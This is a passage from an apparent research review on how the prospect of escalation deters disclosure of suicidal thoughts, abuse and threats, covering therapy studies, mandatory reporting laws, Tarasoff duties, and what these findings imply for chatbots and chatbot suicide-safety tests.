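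The table below uses the earlier formula, *d* / (1 − *d*), to show how much benefit escalation would have to add to make up for each loss.

| Comparison | Rate when nobody else will know | Rate when others may find out | Share lost (*d*) | Good that escalation must add, as a multiple of *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lothen-Kline and colleagues: suicidal thoughts, parents may hear | 8% | 1% | 88% | 7 |
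| Anestis and Green: suicidal thoughts, referral possible | 9.4% | 6.0% | 36% | 0.57 |
| Ford and colleagues: would return to the doctor, some exceptions | 72% | 62% | 14% | 0.16 |

The losses are largest where people have the most to fear, as we would expect if consequences caused them. But the groups, questions and methods also differed, so we can't tell from the table how much larger the loss is when a parent is involved than when a military clinic is.

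We can't assume that any of these values of *d* apply to chatbots. Someone filling in a research form gains little by answering truthfully, so even a small risk may make them deny suicidal thoughts. But a person who tells a chatbot about such thoughts wants something from the conversation and may accept more risk to get it.

### What people in therapy keep back

Therapy is a better comparison in that respect, since patients go there for help. In *Non-disclosing youth*, McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and had seen a mental health professional. Of those who answered the question, 39% (191 people) had never told the professional about the thoughts.

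The most common reason people gave for not telling a professional about their suicidal thoughts, chosen by 133 people, was a worry that the professional would not keep the information confidential. McGillivray and colleagues report this as 25.9% of the whole sample, but only people who had kept quiet were asked why, and about 70% of them gave this reason. They could tick several reasons. Suicidal thoughts interfered with life less than other problems did for 81 people, 80 expected the thoughts to pass, and 61 said that the professional had never asked.

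So confidentiality played some part in the silence of about a quarter of these suicidal young patients. Fewer than that would have spoken up if promised complete confidentiality, because some would have kept quiet for their other reasons. The survey also leaves out young people who were so worried about confidentiality that they never saw a professional.

Of the 191 patients who hid their thoughts from the professional, 111 had told someone else and 80 had told nobody. *Characterizing Silence*, a study of adolescents, calls telling others but not the professional "selective nondisclosure". For the 111, *v* is smaller because somebody else already knows.

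Blanchard (2017), in *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, asked 107 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts to explain in their own words why it was hard to be honest. This avoided suggesting reasons to them, as a checklist can. Nearly three quarters described practical consequences, and 52% mentioned involuntary hospitalisation. Only 28% wrote about shame or other painful feelings. Embarrassment was the top reason in the survey by Levy and colleagues, but that survey also covered other secrets, and people may hide different subjects for different reasons.

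The clients in Blanchard's study expected hospitalization to lead to unwanted medication, their families finding out, lost wages or a child going into foster care. Another 17% hid their thoughts partly to keep control of the therapy, since they expected the therapist to panic and talk about nothing but suicide. Therapists can therefore deter people from disclosing suicidal thoughts by overreacting, even if they don't call anyone.

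These reasons are self-reported, and people do not always know why they kept quiet. Fear of hospital may be easier to admit, even to oneself, than shame. Blanchard's participants had all chosen to answer detailed questions about this secret, so the 52% is not an estimate for everyone who hides suicidal thoughts. But it agrees with the direct comparisons, in which people answered differently when the consequences of telling were different.

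The fear also spreads among people who have never been in hospital. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* (Roske, Ragnini and colleagues, 2026) analysed 98 popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. Of the 90 that gave a reason for lying, 31 portrayed disclosure as leading to punishment, and nine of these described hospitalisation after an honest answer. The videos had more than 73 million views in total. People post what will entertain, so the sample cannot show how common such experiences are. But people are deterred by what they expect to happen, and some viewers will have formed their expectations from videos like these.

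### Telling the thought and hiding the plan

Surveys usually record only whether a person disclosed suicidal thoughts. In interviews, people describe mentioning the thoughts but leaving out whatever they think would make the listener act.

Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *I just held it to myself*, interviewed 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after giving birth. One told her therapist about the thoughts but never said how close she was to acting on them, because she wanted to talk without being hospitalised. Another played down thoughts of harming herself because she expected doctors to commit her before trying therapy or medication. Most of the 13 also feared being judged unfit mothers, and some denied everything so that nobody would take the baby.

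British patients also described hiding suicidal thoughts. *Hopeless but supported in that hopelessness* (Fedorowicz, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) collected written accounts from 41 people about talking to a GP, or family doctor. One still refused to say whether their suicidal thoughts were active and always played them down, for fear that the GP would have them detained in hospital or tell their parents.

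This kind of partial disclosure is especially harmful because a patient who mentions suicidal thoughts but hides a plan looks like one of the many people who will never make an attempt. If every patient kept mentioning suicidal thoughts but half of those with a plan stopped mentioning it, counting disclosures would make *d* appear to be zero.

People also hold back because they do not know the rules. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, ran online focus groups with 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. One student who was seeing a university counsellor in another state hesitated to be honest because they did not know the reporting laws there or what the counsellor would do. A client in Blanchard's study knew that therapists may discuss suicide without hospitalising anyone who is not at "immediate risk", but did not know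 what that meant: "A week, a month, a year?" Even a rule that clinicians seldom apply can frighten people who cannot tell whom it covers.

Expecting no useful response can also deter people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Some of those whom Kobylski and colleagues interviewed kept quiet because they thought the doctor could not help, or was asking only to complete a form. Interviewees were most satisfied when a disclosure led to definite action. One texted her obstetrician that she was going to hospital with thoughts of harming herself, and the obstetrician called ahead so that staff saw her at once. She welcomed this escalation because she had already decided to go. These people feared losing control over what happened next, but they still wanted a response.

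### After a breach

The surveys and interviews above mostly concern consequences that people expected. Fox and colleagues asked what happened after therapists told parents. They used Instagram advertisements to recruit Americans aged 13 to 17 who had been in mental health treatment and had a history of suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-injury. Between 945 and 1,495 answered each part of the survey. Their most commonly named barrier to telling either a therapist or a paediatrician was worry that the clinician would tell their parents. Fear of hospital was the second most common barrier to telling a therapist.

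Among the adolescents, 48% had experienced what Fox and colleagues call a non-collaborative breach, in which a therapist told a parent without permission or forced the adolescent to do it. In a collaborative breach, the adolescent gave permission or the therapist helped them tell the parent. The researchers grouped 778 adolescents by what their therapists had done and compared the groups.

| What therapists had done | Adolescents | Disclosure to therapists afterwards |
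|---|---|---|
| Only non-collaborative breaches | 64 | Most hiding and lying; lowest expected chance of telling a therapist in future |
| Both types | 456 | More hiding and lying than with no breach; about the same expected chance of telling |
| Only collaborative breaches | 155 | Most often reported no effect on the relationship; many became more open in therapy |
| No breach | 103 | The comparison group |

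Adolescents who had experienced any non-collaborative breach of confidentiality most often said it had harmed their trust in therapists, their relationship with their parents and their mental health, including by strengthening their urges to hurt themselves. Those who had experienced only collaborative breaches mostly reported no such harm, though their parents also found out. This suggests that how a therapist tells a parent matters at least as much as whether the parent finds out.

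This doesn't prove that collaboration caused the better outcomes. Therapists can usually get permission from patients who trust them and whose parents are likely to be kind, so the collaborative group may have been better off from the start. Therapists may also override patients more often when the danger is greater. The adolescents judged in hindsight what the breach had changed, and about 95% of those who gave their sex had been assigned female at birth. A study would have to follow patients from before the breach to separate its effect from the circumstances that led to it.

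Fedorowicz and colleagues collected one account in which a breach of confidentiality seems to have added to a patient's distress, at least for a while. A 17-year-old mentioned suicide to a locum, a GP standing in for the usual one, and was too anxious to answer when he asked for a reason to stay alive. The locum called an ambulance and then the parents, who had known nothing about the patient's mental health. The patient felt humiliated, and so ashamed of the locum's reaction that they wanted to end everything. The locum may have judged the danger correctly, and the patient survived to describe what happened.

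Ruiz-Canela and colleagues point to a harder case, in which trouble at home made the adolescent suicidal. Telling the parents may then increase the danger, and an adolescent who foresees this has a good reason to keep quiet.

### Are those in most danger the most likely to hide it?

In McGillivray and colleagues' study, the young people who had told their professional had more severe suicidal thoughts, on average, than those who had not, and 59% of them had attempted suicide, compared with 28% of those who kept quiet. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, found a similar pattern among 100 adolescents in psychiatric hospital. Of those with suicidal thoughts, 75% had told someone about them, and of those who had attempted suicide, 83.7% had told someone about the attempt.

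Both results are biased towards openness. Many adolescents are in hospital because somebody found out. An attempt can also leave injuries that need treating and explaining, and someone who has been suicidal for years has had more chances to tell. The order was reversed among Fox and colleagues' participants, who did not have to be in hospital to take part, with 78% having told someone about suicidal thoughts and 73% about an attempt. They also rated themselves less honest with clinicians about attempts than about suicidal thoughts, and most honest about self-injury without a wish to die.

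Roske and colleagues cite research in which half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in the month before. Some were presumably hiding them, but others may have told the truth and become suicidal later. A denial is therefore poor reassurance, but the figure doesn't show how many denials were lies.

A small group of people hide suicidal thoughts to keep suicide open as an option. Nine of Blanchard's 107 clients gave this reason, though none described an immediate intention to act. These are the people Freedenthal described, and better explanations are unlikely to persuade them to disclose their thoughts.

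The people most afraid of consequences are the hardest to recruit. *Understanding adolescents’ perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care* required a parent's permission for participants under 18, so it probably missed adolescents who were hiding their thoughts from their parents. Ruiz-Canela and colleagues describe a depression screening programme in which the same requirement disproportionately excluded high-risk students. Fox and colleagues obtained a waiver of parental permission, which makes their sample more useful here. Ghosh and colleagues excluded anyone with an intense recent wish to die, for safety.

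On balance, people in more danger seem more likely to have told somebody at some time, but less likely to tell a professional everything while the danger lasts. A system that reacts only to explicit plans or intent would depend on people disclosing what they have most reason to leave out.

### Does it help to explain the rules in advance?

Most of these researchers recommend that clinicians explain clearly when they would tell someone else, and many patients want the same. When Blanchard asked clients what their therapist could do differently, nearly half wanted some assurance about reporting or hospitalisation. Focus group participants wanted any automated service to be explicit about the limits of confidentiality, and the chatbot users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked openness about privacy highly.

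But people who want to know the rules may not be willing to talk once they know them. In McGillivray and colleagues' survey, 340 of the 513 said they would be more likely to tell a professional if they knew it would stay confidential. They wanted secrecy, so a frank account of its limits might disappoint them.

Ford and colleagues' trial is the best evidence on this because it included a doctor who explained that confidentiality had exceptions. The share of pupils willing to return was 53% when the doctor did not mention confidentiality, 62% when the doctor promised it with exceptions and 72% when the promise was complete. Explaining the exceptions produced about half the gain of an unlimited promise. With fewer than 200 pupils in each group, the trial can't quite rule out chance as the reason for the nine-point gain over not mentioning confidentiality.

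The adolescents in Lothen-Kline and colleagues' study reacted very differently to an explanation of the limits of confidentiality than Ford and colleagues' pupils did. One likely reason is that the studies made different comparisons. Ford and colleagues compared an explanation with silence, which left pupils to imagine the worst. Lothen-Kline and colleagues compared a warning with a promise of confidentiality, so the warning could only be bad news. The warning was also specifically about parents and suicide, rather than a doctor's exceptions to confidentiality in general.

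If this is right, explaining the rules helps when people overestimate the consequences of telling and does harm when they underestimate them. Some of Blanchard's clients believed that any mention of suicide would put them in a locked ward. If such a client puts the chance at one in two when it is really one in fifty, a therapist who explains this removes most of the reason for hiding. Someone who assumes that nobody will ever read their conversation with a chatbot puts the chance of consequences at zero, so any truthful warning will raise their estimate.

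Not all chatbot users make that assumption. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study suggested that they might tell a non-judgemental automated program more than they would tell a crisis line worker, but only if they stayed anonymous, and some worried that their phone number could identify them. A clear and narrow rule about when a company would call the police could reassure users who already fear that it might.

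Knowing a clinician well can partly replace an explanation of what they will do if a patient mentions suicide. A patient in Fedorowicz and colleagues' study found it much easier to talk about suicide with a long-standing GP because "I know what she will say, and do." The patient had learned this over many appointments, and the GP could discuss hopelessness without arranging a hospital admission. A company's terms of service are unlikely to earn the same trust, even if they describe the same rule.

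When the rules are clear, people can also work out what to leave out. One of Blanchard's clients, who had been through the mental health system, wrote that everyone with such experience knows exactly what to say to therapists. Explaining the rules might therefore lead more people to mention suicidal thoughts but fewer to admit that they have a plan. Ford and colleagues measured willingness to disclose sensitive matters in general, so their trial could not have detected this pattern. To test for it, researchers would have to vary how precisely they describe the threshold for escalation and then compare reports of thoughts, plans and intent separately.

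## What have compulsory reporting laws done to the disclosure of abuse?

Mandatory reporting laws require escalation, so they show what happens when the person who hears a disclosure has little say in what follows. The people affected have very different things to lose, so a result for one group is a poor guide to the others. An adult whose partner is violent may lose a home, an income or the children after a report. A person who has abused a child may go to prison. A child may lose a parent, or may go on living with one who now knows that the child told.

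### Adults with violent partners

Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, analysed an anonymous survey of 2,462 adults who wanted help for themselves from the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. The survey was offered for six weeks in the spring of 2015 to people waiting for an online chat. Of the adults surveyed, 35% had at some time not asked someone for help because they feared that the law would require that person to report it. The share was 36.8% among women, 21.7% among men and 56.3% among transgender and gender non-conforming people, though only 32 people in the last group answered.

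People most often avoided telling family and friends (29%), then doctors and mental health workers (27.5%). Of the 718 who wrote an answer, 19.4% had turned to nobody. Few people think of a friend as a mandated reporter, but 18 states required every adult to report suspected child abuse, so a friend might have had to report a violent home with children in it. Others probably feared a law that did not apply to their friends, and Lippy and colleagues suggest that many people misunderstand these laws.

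Respondents' most common fear about the authorities was that they would arrest the partner. One respondent expected that "he would go to jail and get out and kill me", and another would have lost the family's only income. The next most common fear was losing their children, which almost only women mentioned. Most states count a child's exposure to violence between adults as harm, so a mother who describes her partner's violence may be investigated herself. One respondent wrote that officials had removed the children and charged the respondent with "allowing domestic violence to happen to me".

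Professionals often warn people that they may have to report what they hear. About 15% of the respondents had been warned, and 60.7% of those 341 people changed what they said because of it. In their written answers, about a third of those who changed what they said described leaving things out or misrepresenting them, 22.7% stopped seeking help, either from that person or from everyone, and only 2.5% told everything in order to set off a report. If the written answers are typical, about one in seven of those warned stopped seeking help. Some of this silence is intended, because the warning lets people avoid a report they do not want. But any help they then get is based on an incomplete or false account of their lives. One wrote, "I did not disclose the most important problems, domestic violence and abuse."

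Someone had reported the disclosures of 8.2% of respondents. Of the 168 people who rated the result, 51.2% said the report had made things much worse, and 1.8%, or three people, said it had made things much better. *There's no one I can trust*, by Lippy, Burk and Hobart, gives a fuller breakdown for all 3,616 people who took the survey, including minors and people seeking help for someone else. Among those whose disclosures had been reported, 62% said the report made things worse, 20% said it made no difference and 18% said it made things better. Only 31% had received any preparation before the report. Several described partners who became more violent after the police came and left without making an arrest. Others said a report had helped. One wrote that it "got us away from our abuser", and another that child protection workers had begun to monitor the abuser.

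These ratings come from people who were looking for help with violence in 2015. Someone whose partner left for good after a report has little reason to contact a hotline, so the survey probably missed many cases in which reporting helped. It also missed people too frightened to contact a hotline, and about 60% of those invited did not take part. Respondents could not always know whether the law had required a report or someone had chosen to make one. The 35% includes anyone who had ever avoided telling one person, and many of them had told somebody else, so it does not measure *d*, the share of people who stay silent because a disclosure might be escalated.

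The evaluation of Kentucky's law is more favourable. Until 2017 Kentucky required reports of suspected partner violence even when the victim was an adult. In *Understanding the Impact of Intimate Partner Violence Mandatory Reporting Law*, Bledsoe, Yankeelov and colleagues (2004) found that every victim whom officials could locate received at least safety planning and information about local services. Some also received counselling, legal help, material support or a referral to a shelter. Police made fewer than half of the reports, and a wide range of professionals made the rest. Bledsoe and colleagues concluded that such a law can bring victims more services while respecting their autonomy, because victims may refuse the services.

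However, refusing a service after a report is different from refusing the report, and a count of services does not show whether the violence stopped. A later Kentucky study by Jordan and Pritchard, summarised by Lippy and colleagues, found that few survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright, but nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a shelter if they had known it would report their abuse. Survivors may think the law is good for other people, as in the title of Coulter and Chez's 1997 paper on victims' opinions, *Domestic violence victims support mandatory reporting: For others*.

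Both sets of findings may be right, because they describe different kinds of report. In Kentucky a report brought a safety plan and an offer of shelter. In the hotline survey it often brought the police, and in one case the partner spent a night in jail and came home the next day. For reports like these, *b*, the extra good that escalation adds, may well be negative. If so, such reports would do harm even if they deterred nobody from disclosing abuse.

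### People who have abused a child

Maryland already required physicians to report abuse they suspected when examining a child. In 1988 the state extended this duty to adult patients' disclosures of child sexual abuse they had committed while in treatment, and in 1989 to abuse they had committed before treatment began. Fred Berlin, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues Malin and Dean compared disclosures at the university's Sexual Disorders Clinic before and after these changes.

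The Los Angeles Times article *Effectiveness of Making Therapists Report All Child Abuse Questioned* reports that an average of 21 patients a year at a clinic disclosed abuse that took place during their treatment, but none did after the law changed in 1988. About seven abusers a year referred themselves to the clinic before the 1989 change, 73 over ten years, and none did afterwards. The timing fits the wording of each law. A patient already in treatment could stay and keep quiet about new abuse, but under the 1989 law anyone who came to the clinic because of past abuse would have had something reportable to disclose from the first appointment.

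The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If abusers had kept referring themselves independently at an average of seven a year, a year with none would occur less than once in a thousand years. A more serious weakness is that the data come from a single clinic, and less than two years passed between the second change and publication in April 1991. The amendments were controversial, and the publicity may have frightened people more than the law alone would have. Some abusers may have gone to clinics elsewhere, or come back once the publicity died down.

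Berlin concluded that the laws led to fewer abused children being identified and fewer abusers getting treatment. In the earlier formula, *d* equals 1 and the good that escalation would have to add becomes infinite, because a duty to report confessions cannot help any child if nobody confesses. Under the older arrangement, though, clinicians who learned of continuing abuse could leave the child where the abuse was happening. The newspaper's account does not show how often that happened or whether treatment stopped the abuse, so it is unknown how many children the 21 disclosures a year had protected.

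Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at the University of Massachusetts, accepted that therapists should protect someone in danger. But he objected to laws that require reports of abuse from years earlier, when the child may have grown up or left home and is unlikely to be harmed again. Virginia Weisz, a lawyer who taught mental health professionals about reporting, replied that psychiatrists tend to take the patient's side and forget the victim. She wanted to keep the reporting requirement but have the authorities treat abusers more leniently if they had sought treatment. That might make abusers less reluctant to seek treatment, but only if they already knew about the leniency and believed in it.

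A battered woman who keeps quiet bears most of the consequences herself, unless she has children, but when a child abuser keeps quiet, the child bears them. The value of an abuser's disclosure, *v*, therefore depends mainly on how it affects the child. It is large if the disclosure leads to treatment that stops the abuse, but could be zero or negative if the conversation only relieves the abuser's guilt.

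### Children

Canada's provinces introduced mandatory reporting at different times, from Ontario in 1965 to Prince Edward Island in 1981. *Does mandatory reporting legislation increase contact with child protection?* (Tonmyr, Mathews and colleagues, 2018) examines the effect of these laws using a 2012 survey of 18,561 adults born in Canada. The survey asked about physical abuse, sexual abuse and exposure to partner violence in childhood, and whether the person had seen or talked to anyone from a child protection organisation before the age of 16. The table gives the share who had such contact.

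| Childhood experience | Born in or before 1965 | Born after 1965, but no later than the year of their province's law | Born after their province's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three kinds of maltreatment | 4.1% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| Sexual abuse | 6.2% | 8.2% | 24.1% |
| Kicked, bitten, punched, choked, burned or attacked more than ten times | 11.6% | 38.1% | 43.9% |
| All three kinds of maltreatment | 16.6% | 22.6% | 47.8% |
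| None reported | 1.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Tonmyr and colleagues conclude that the laws increased contact, particularly for severe and frequent maltreatment. The rise is large, but comparing generations cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of other changes in those decades, such as the growth of child protection services and greater willingness to talk about abuse. The middle column is also an imperfect comparison, because many of those people were still small children when their province's law came in. The researchers also knew only where people lived in 2012, not where they grew up. Still, the pattern for sexual abuse is what one would expect if the laws mattered, with little change in the middle group and a threefold rise among those born after the law.

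Even after the laws, 85% of the people who reported maltreatment had no contact with child protection as children. It is unclear whether contact helped the rest, which Tonmyr and colleagues call "an important, unanswered question".

Laws may also matter less than the judgement of the people who apply them, since doctors must decide how much suspicion is enough with or without a law. Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, compared 1,581 paediatricians in Germany, where reporting suspected abuse is not compulsory, with paediatricians in the United States, where it is. They concluded that inconsistencies in doctors' own thinking influence reporting more than legislation does.

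The strongest objection to reporting an adult's abuse without consent is that it overrides the victim's autonomy, and this objection is weaker for children. A woman with a violent partner may already be planning to leave, but a seven-year-old cannot leave, may not know that what is happening is abuse, and may depend on the abuser for food and shelter. Many victims could not tell anyone in words. *Educating early childhood care and education providers to improve knowledge and attitudes* reports that 47% of American children in substantiated cases are five or younger, and that nearly three quarters of the children who die are under three. For these children the law relies on adults noticing signs such as a bruise or a missed meal, so there are few disclosures for it to deter.

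The argument from autonomy grows stronger again as children get older. Some American states require a report of any sexual violence against a minor, whatever the circumstances, according to *It Would’ve Been So Beautiful*, a 2026 study of adolescent survivors. A 17-year-old assaulted by a classmate may want medical care without a police investigation, and the law can make that impossible. The study argues that such policies are incompatible with what adolescents need after an assault.

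Dependence does not stop children from being afraid, so deterrence can affect them too. Among the under-18s in the full hotline sample, 48% had avoided asking someone for help because they feared a report, compared with 31% to 33% of the older age groups. Some of these minors were probably in violent relationships and others in violent homes, but the survey did not separate the two. A child also has more to fear from a report that fails. In 2020, American authorities substantiated 17% of child abuse reports, according to *Protocolized abuse screening to decrease provider bias*. Many of the other reports may have been true but impossible to prove, and in those cases the child remains with an adult who may now be angry and more careful. One hotline user wrote that after a report the abuser "just makes sure no one is listening to us".

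Reporting may still be worthwhile even if it deters many children from telling. Suppose that the prospect of a report stops half of them. Each report then has to add, on average, as much good as telling does without a report. If only the 17% of reports that the authorities substantiate do any good, and the rest do no harm, each substantiated report has to do about six times as much good as an unreported conversation. Rescuing a child from continuing abuse could easily be worth that much, especially if the conversation would otherwise have changed nothing at home. But if unsubstantiated reports lead to beatings, the substantiated ones have to make up for that harm too, and there are about five unsubstantiated reports for every substantiated one.

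### Threats and the homicide rate

Laws modelled on the Tarasoff rulings oblige therapists to act on threats to kill. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raise a state's homicide rate by 5%, or 0.4 deaths per 100,000 people. The proposed explanation is that some dangerous patients avoid therapy or hide their violent thoughts, and some therapists refuse to treat them, so violence that treatment might have prevented still happens.

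An earlier version of the work, Edwards (2011), in *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, sets out the method. States adopted their laws in different years and forms. Some require a warning, while others merely permit one. Edwards used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law with the changes in other states over the same years. In simplified form, the equation for each state and year is

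ln(homicide rate) = *α* × (mandatory law) + *β* × (discretionary law) + controls + state effect + year effect.

Each law variable equals 1 when the state has that kind of law and 0 otherwise. The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the year effect removes national rises and falls. The main estimates also allow each state its own trend. Because the equation uses the logarithm of the rate, an *α* of 0.05 means the rate rises by about 5%.

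The estimated effect on homicides, *α*, was 0.058 when a law counted from the year it passed and 0.045 when it counted from the next full year. The standard errors were 0.030 and 0.019, so the first estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a rise of about 12%. The rise was larger, at 10% to 13%, for homicides in which the killer was not a stranger. This fits the explanation, since a therapist's duty usually concerns a victim whom the patient can identify. The passage of a law did not predict homicides two years earlier, which is some evidence that states did not pass the laws because killings were already rising.

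The size of the effect is hard to believe. Edwards cites an estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of killings in the United Kingdom. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise all homicides by 5%. Edwards replies that the relevant group is larger, because it also includes people whom the law kept out of treatment. That may be true, but neither version of the study measures how many people avoided treatment.

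Some of the evidence that these laws make patients less willing to disclose comes from surveys of therapists. In one, a quarter said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and in a later one, 60% said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. Edwards warns that therapists have a motive to exaggerate, since the laws expose them to lawsuits.

Edwards's other checks are weaker than they look. Many states adopted their laws in the second half of the 1980s, when crack cocaine was driving up killings in some cities far more than in others. Edwards controlled for this with cocaine arrests and drug deaths but acknowledges that good measures are scarce. Edwards also tested for an effect on manslaughter, which a duty to warn should not change. In the thesis, the estimates for manslaughter are almost exactly the same as those for homicide, with identical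 standard errors, which looks like a copying mistake. The estimate from a second version of the test is compatible with anything from an 18% fall to a 12% rise, so it cannot rule out a 5% rise in manslaughter, which would suggest that something other than the laws was at work.

Researchers also disagree about which states have a duty. *The Tarasoff Rule* (Johnson, Persad and Sisti, 2014) notes that a review by Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty, while one by Herbert and colleagues counted 27. The difference comes partly from states such as Alabama and Georgia, whose courts have only indicated that they would impose a duty in the right case. When Edwards analysed four such states separately, killings by people other than strangers were about 16% lower after the courts' statements. The theory that a duty increases killings would predict a rise, or no change if therapists had not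 noticed the statements.

Edwards recommends that states replace mandatory duties with discretionary ones or none. The data do not show that a discretionary law is safer, because its estimated effect on homicide is close to zero but could be anything from a 10% fall to an 11% rise. A more modest reading is that a mandatory duty to warn has not visibly reduced homicide and may have increased it. Dillbary, Edwards and Vars later reached a similar conclusion about suicide in *Why Exempting Negligent Doctors May Reduce Suicide* (2018), suggesting that making psychiatrists more liable when patients kill themselves may be counterproductive.

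Collaboration seems to help with warnings, as it did when therapists told parents. Johnson and colleagues describe research in which therapists said that warnings they had discussed with the patient beforehand helped the relationship or made no difference, while warnings they had not discussed damaged it. California has since moved away from compulsory warnings. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that, under a law that took effect in 2013, therapists must protect a potential victim but may do so without giving a warning. It also notes that a warning can sometimes make a patient more dangerous.

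### What carries over to a chatbot

Public debate about chatbots as mandated reporters has so far concentrated on threats. News Arena's *Should AI be legally mandated to report violent threats?* (2026) asks whether a company that sees warning signs must tell the authorities and whether failing to do so would be negligence. Existing American duties to report abuse are narrow. Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* explains that platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material but may have no duty to report other illegal content. The duty may therefore not apply when a teenager types that an uncle touches her, because she has described abuse rather than shared an image of it.

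If lawmakers extended mandatory reporting to chatbots, much of the benefit might not carry over. The gains in Canada include cases where teachers or doctors saw a child's injuries, but a text chatbot receives only what someone chooses to type. It would rely on disclosure, which people can withhold. Most of its users would also be old enough to read and write, and so old enough to work out what a report would do.

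People living with an abuser face another danger, because the abuser may read their phone. Hotline chats carry the same risk, but a chatbot may keep months of conversation in one place. Once abusers learned that chatbots report, they would have a reason to check those conversations or forbid them. An alert on a shared tablet could provoke the retaliation that survivors feared, before any official had read the report.

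A human reporter usually knows who is speaking and where to find them. Kentucky's services reached the victims whom officials could locate, but a company may have only an email address and an approximate location. It also cannot tell whether the person typing is the account holder, or whether a user who claims to be 12 is a child, a novelist or an adult testing the system. Lippy and colleagues could not verify whether the people who contacted the hotline were suffering violence or committing it, and the answers triggered no automatic action.

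Automatic reports would give abusers a reason to impersonate their victims. Some women in the hotline survey said their partners had threatened to use child welfare agencies and custody courts to punish them. A partner with a woman's phone could type a confession as her, and the company would send it to the authorities. Someone making a false report to an official in person at least has to answer questions and may have to give a name.

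Maryland's experience suggests that people who have abused children would stop confessing to a chatbot if they believed it would report them. Whether that would be a loss depends on how the chatbot had responded to their confessions. The Maryland clinic treated its patients. A chatbot could protect a child by persuading an abuser to enter treatment or leave the home, and reporting would end such conversations. Little would be lost if the chatbot had only listened, because that would not have made the child any safer.

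## How accurately can a conversation show that someone is in danger?

Escalation reaches the right people only if someone can identify them, and a chatbot company has little evidence beyond what its users type. Reading a conversation for danger involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. *Recognition* means noticing that a person is expressing suicidal thoughts, a plan or intent. *Prediction* means working out who will act on them. Recognition can rely largely on what the person types, though people may disguise or play down what they mean. Prediction is also limited because whether someone acts depends partly on what happens after the conversation, such as whether a friend rings or the person starts drinking.

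### Predicting who will act

Nobody predicts suicide well. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from fifty years of research on risk factors such as hopelessness, depression and past attempts. Predictions based on these factors were only slightly better than chance and had not improved in that time. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time, so combining many might work better. But clinicians, who can combine whatever they know about a patient, also do poorly. Robyn Woodford and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of clinicians' predictions of self-harm and found that clinicians had identified fewer than a third of the patients who went on to harm themselves. Only about one in five of the patients they identified later harmed themselves.

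Statistical models can combine hundreds of facts from medical records. Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed such models in 2019 and found that most were fairly good at ranking people by risk. But of the people a typical model flagged as likely to die by suicide, 1% or fewer did. McCoy and Perlis (2025) report having shown that a language model could estimate suicide risk from hospital discharge notes. Those notes contain a diagnosis, a treatment history and a clinician's observations, while a chatbot usually has only the user's own account.

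Much of the difficulty comes from how rare suicide is, even among people with a plan. SAMHSA estimates that 4.9 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2025, and the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention counts a little over 48,000 suicides in 2024. Even if everyone who died had made a plan, only about one in a hundred people with a plan would die within a year. Software that recognised every plan perfectly would therefore still be wrong about 99 times in 100 if it predicted a death from each one. Attempts are more common, at 2.3 million, but even if every attempt followed a plan, fewer than half of the people with a plan would make an attempt that year.

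Recognizing that someone has a suicide plan is still useful, because that person needs a response whether or not they would have died. A chatbot that offers a helpline number to someone who was never going to act does little harm, but a police visit to the same person may do real harm. The case for sending police therefore depends on predicting whether the person will act, which nobody can do reliably.

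### The first tests

Early tests of chatbots used single questions. In October 2024 researchers from RAND, an American research institute, and Harvard put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had rated how much risk each question would suggest if a real user asked it. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that none of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest rating, but ChatGPT directly answered 78% of the high-risk questions and 73% of the low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the chatbots responded differently to the extremes but did not meaningfully distinguish the levels in between.

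Companies have since replaced the models in that test, but their replacements have not improved steadily on the same questions. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test on three later OpenAI models. GPT-5 directly answered 34% of the high-risk questions, GPT-5.1 answered 79% and GPT-5.2 answered 56%.

Whether a chatbot answers directly is also a poor measure of whether it recognized the danger. A nurse, a crime novelist and a suicidal teenager could all type the same question, and someone who asks for advice about their own suicidal thoughts ought to get a direct answer. Another study, published in August 2025, tested how 29 chatbots responded to messages from a suicidal user. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), the researchers rated 14 of them inadequate, 15 marginal and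 none adequate. One chatbot answered "I think I will do it" by praising the user's determination. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave a phone number for the wrong country.

### Open crises

Newer models handle an obvious crisis much better than older ones. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published a test of 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. The test used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania in more than 50,000 conversations, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviours. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users reach human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

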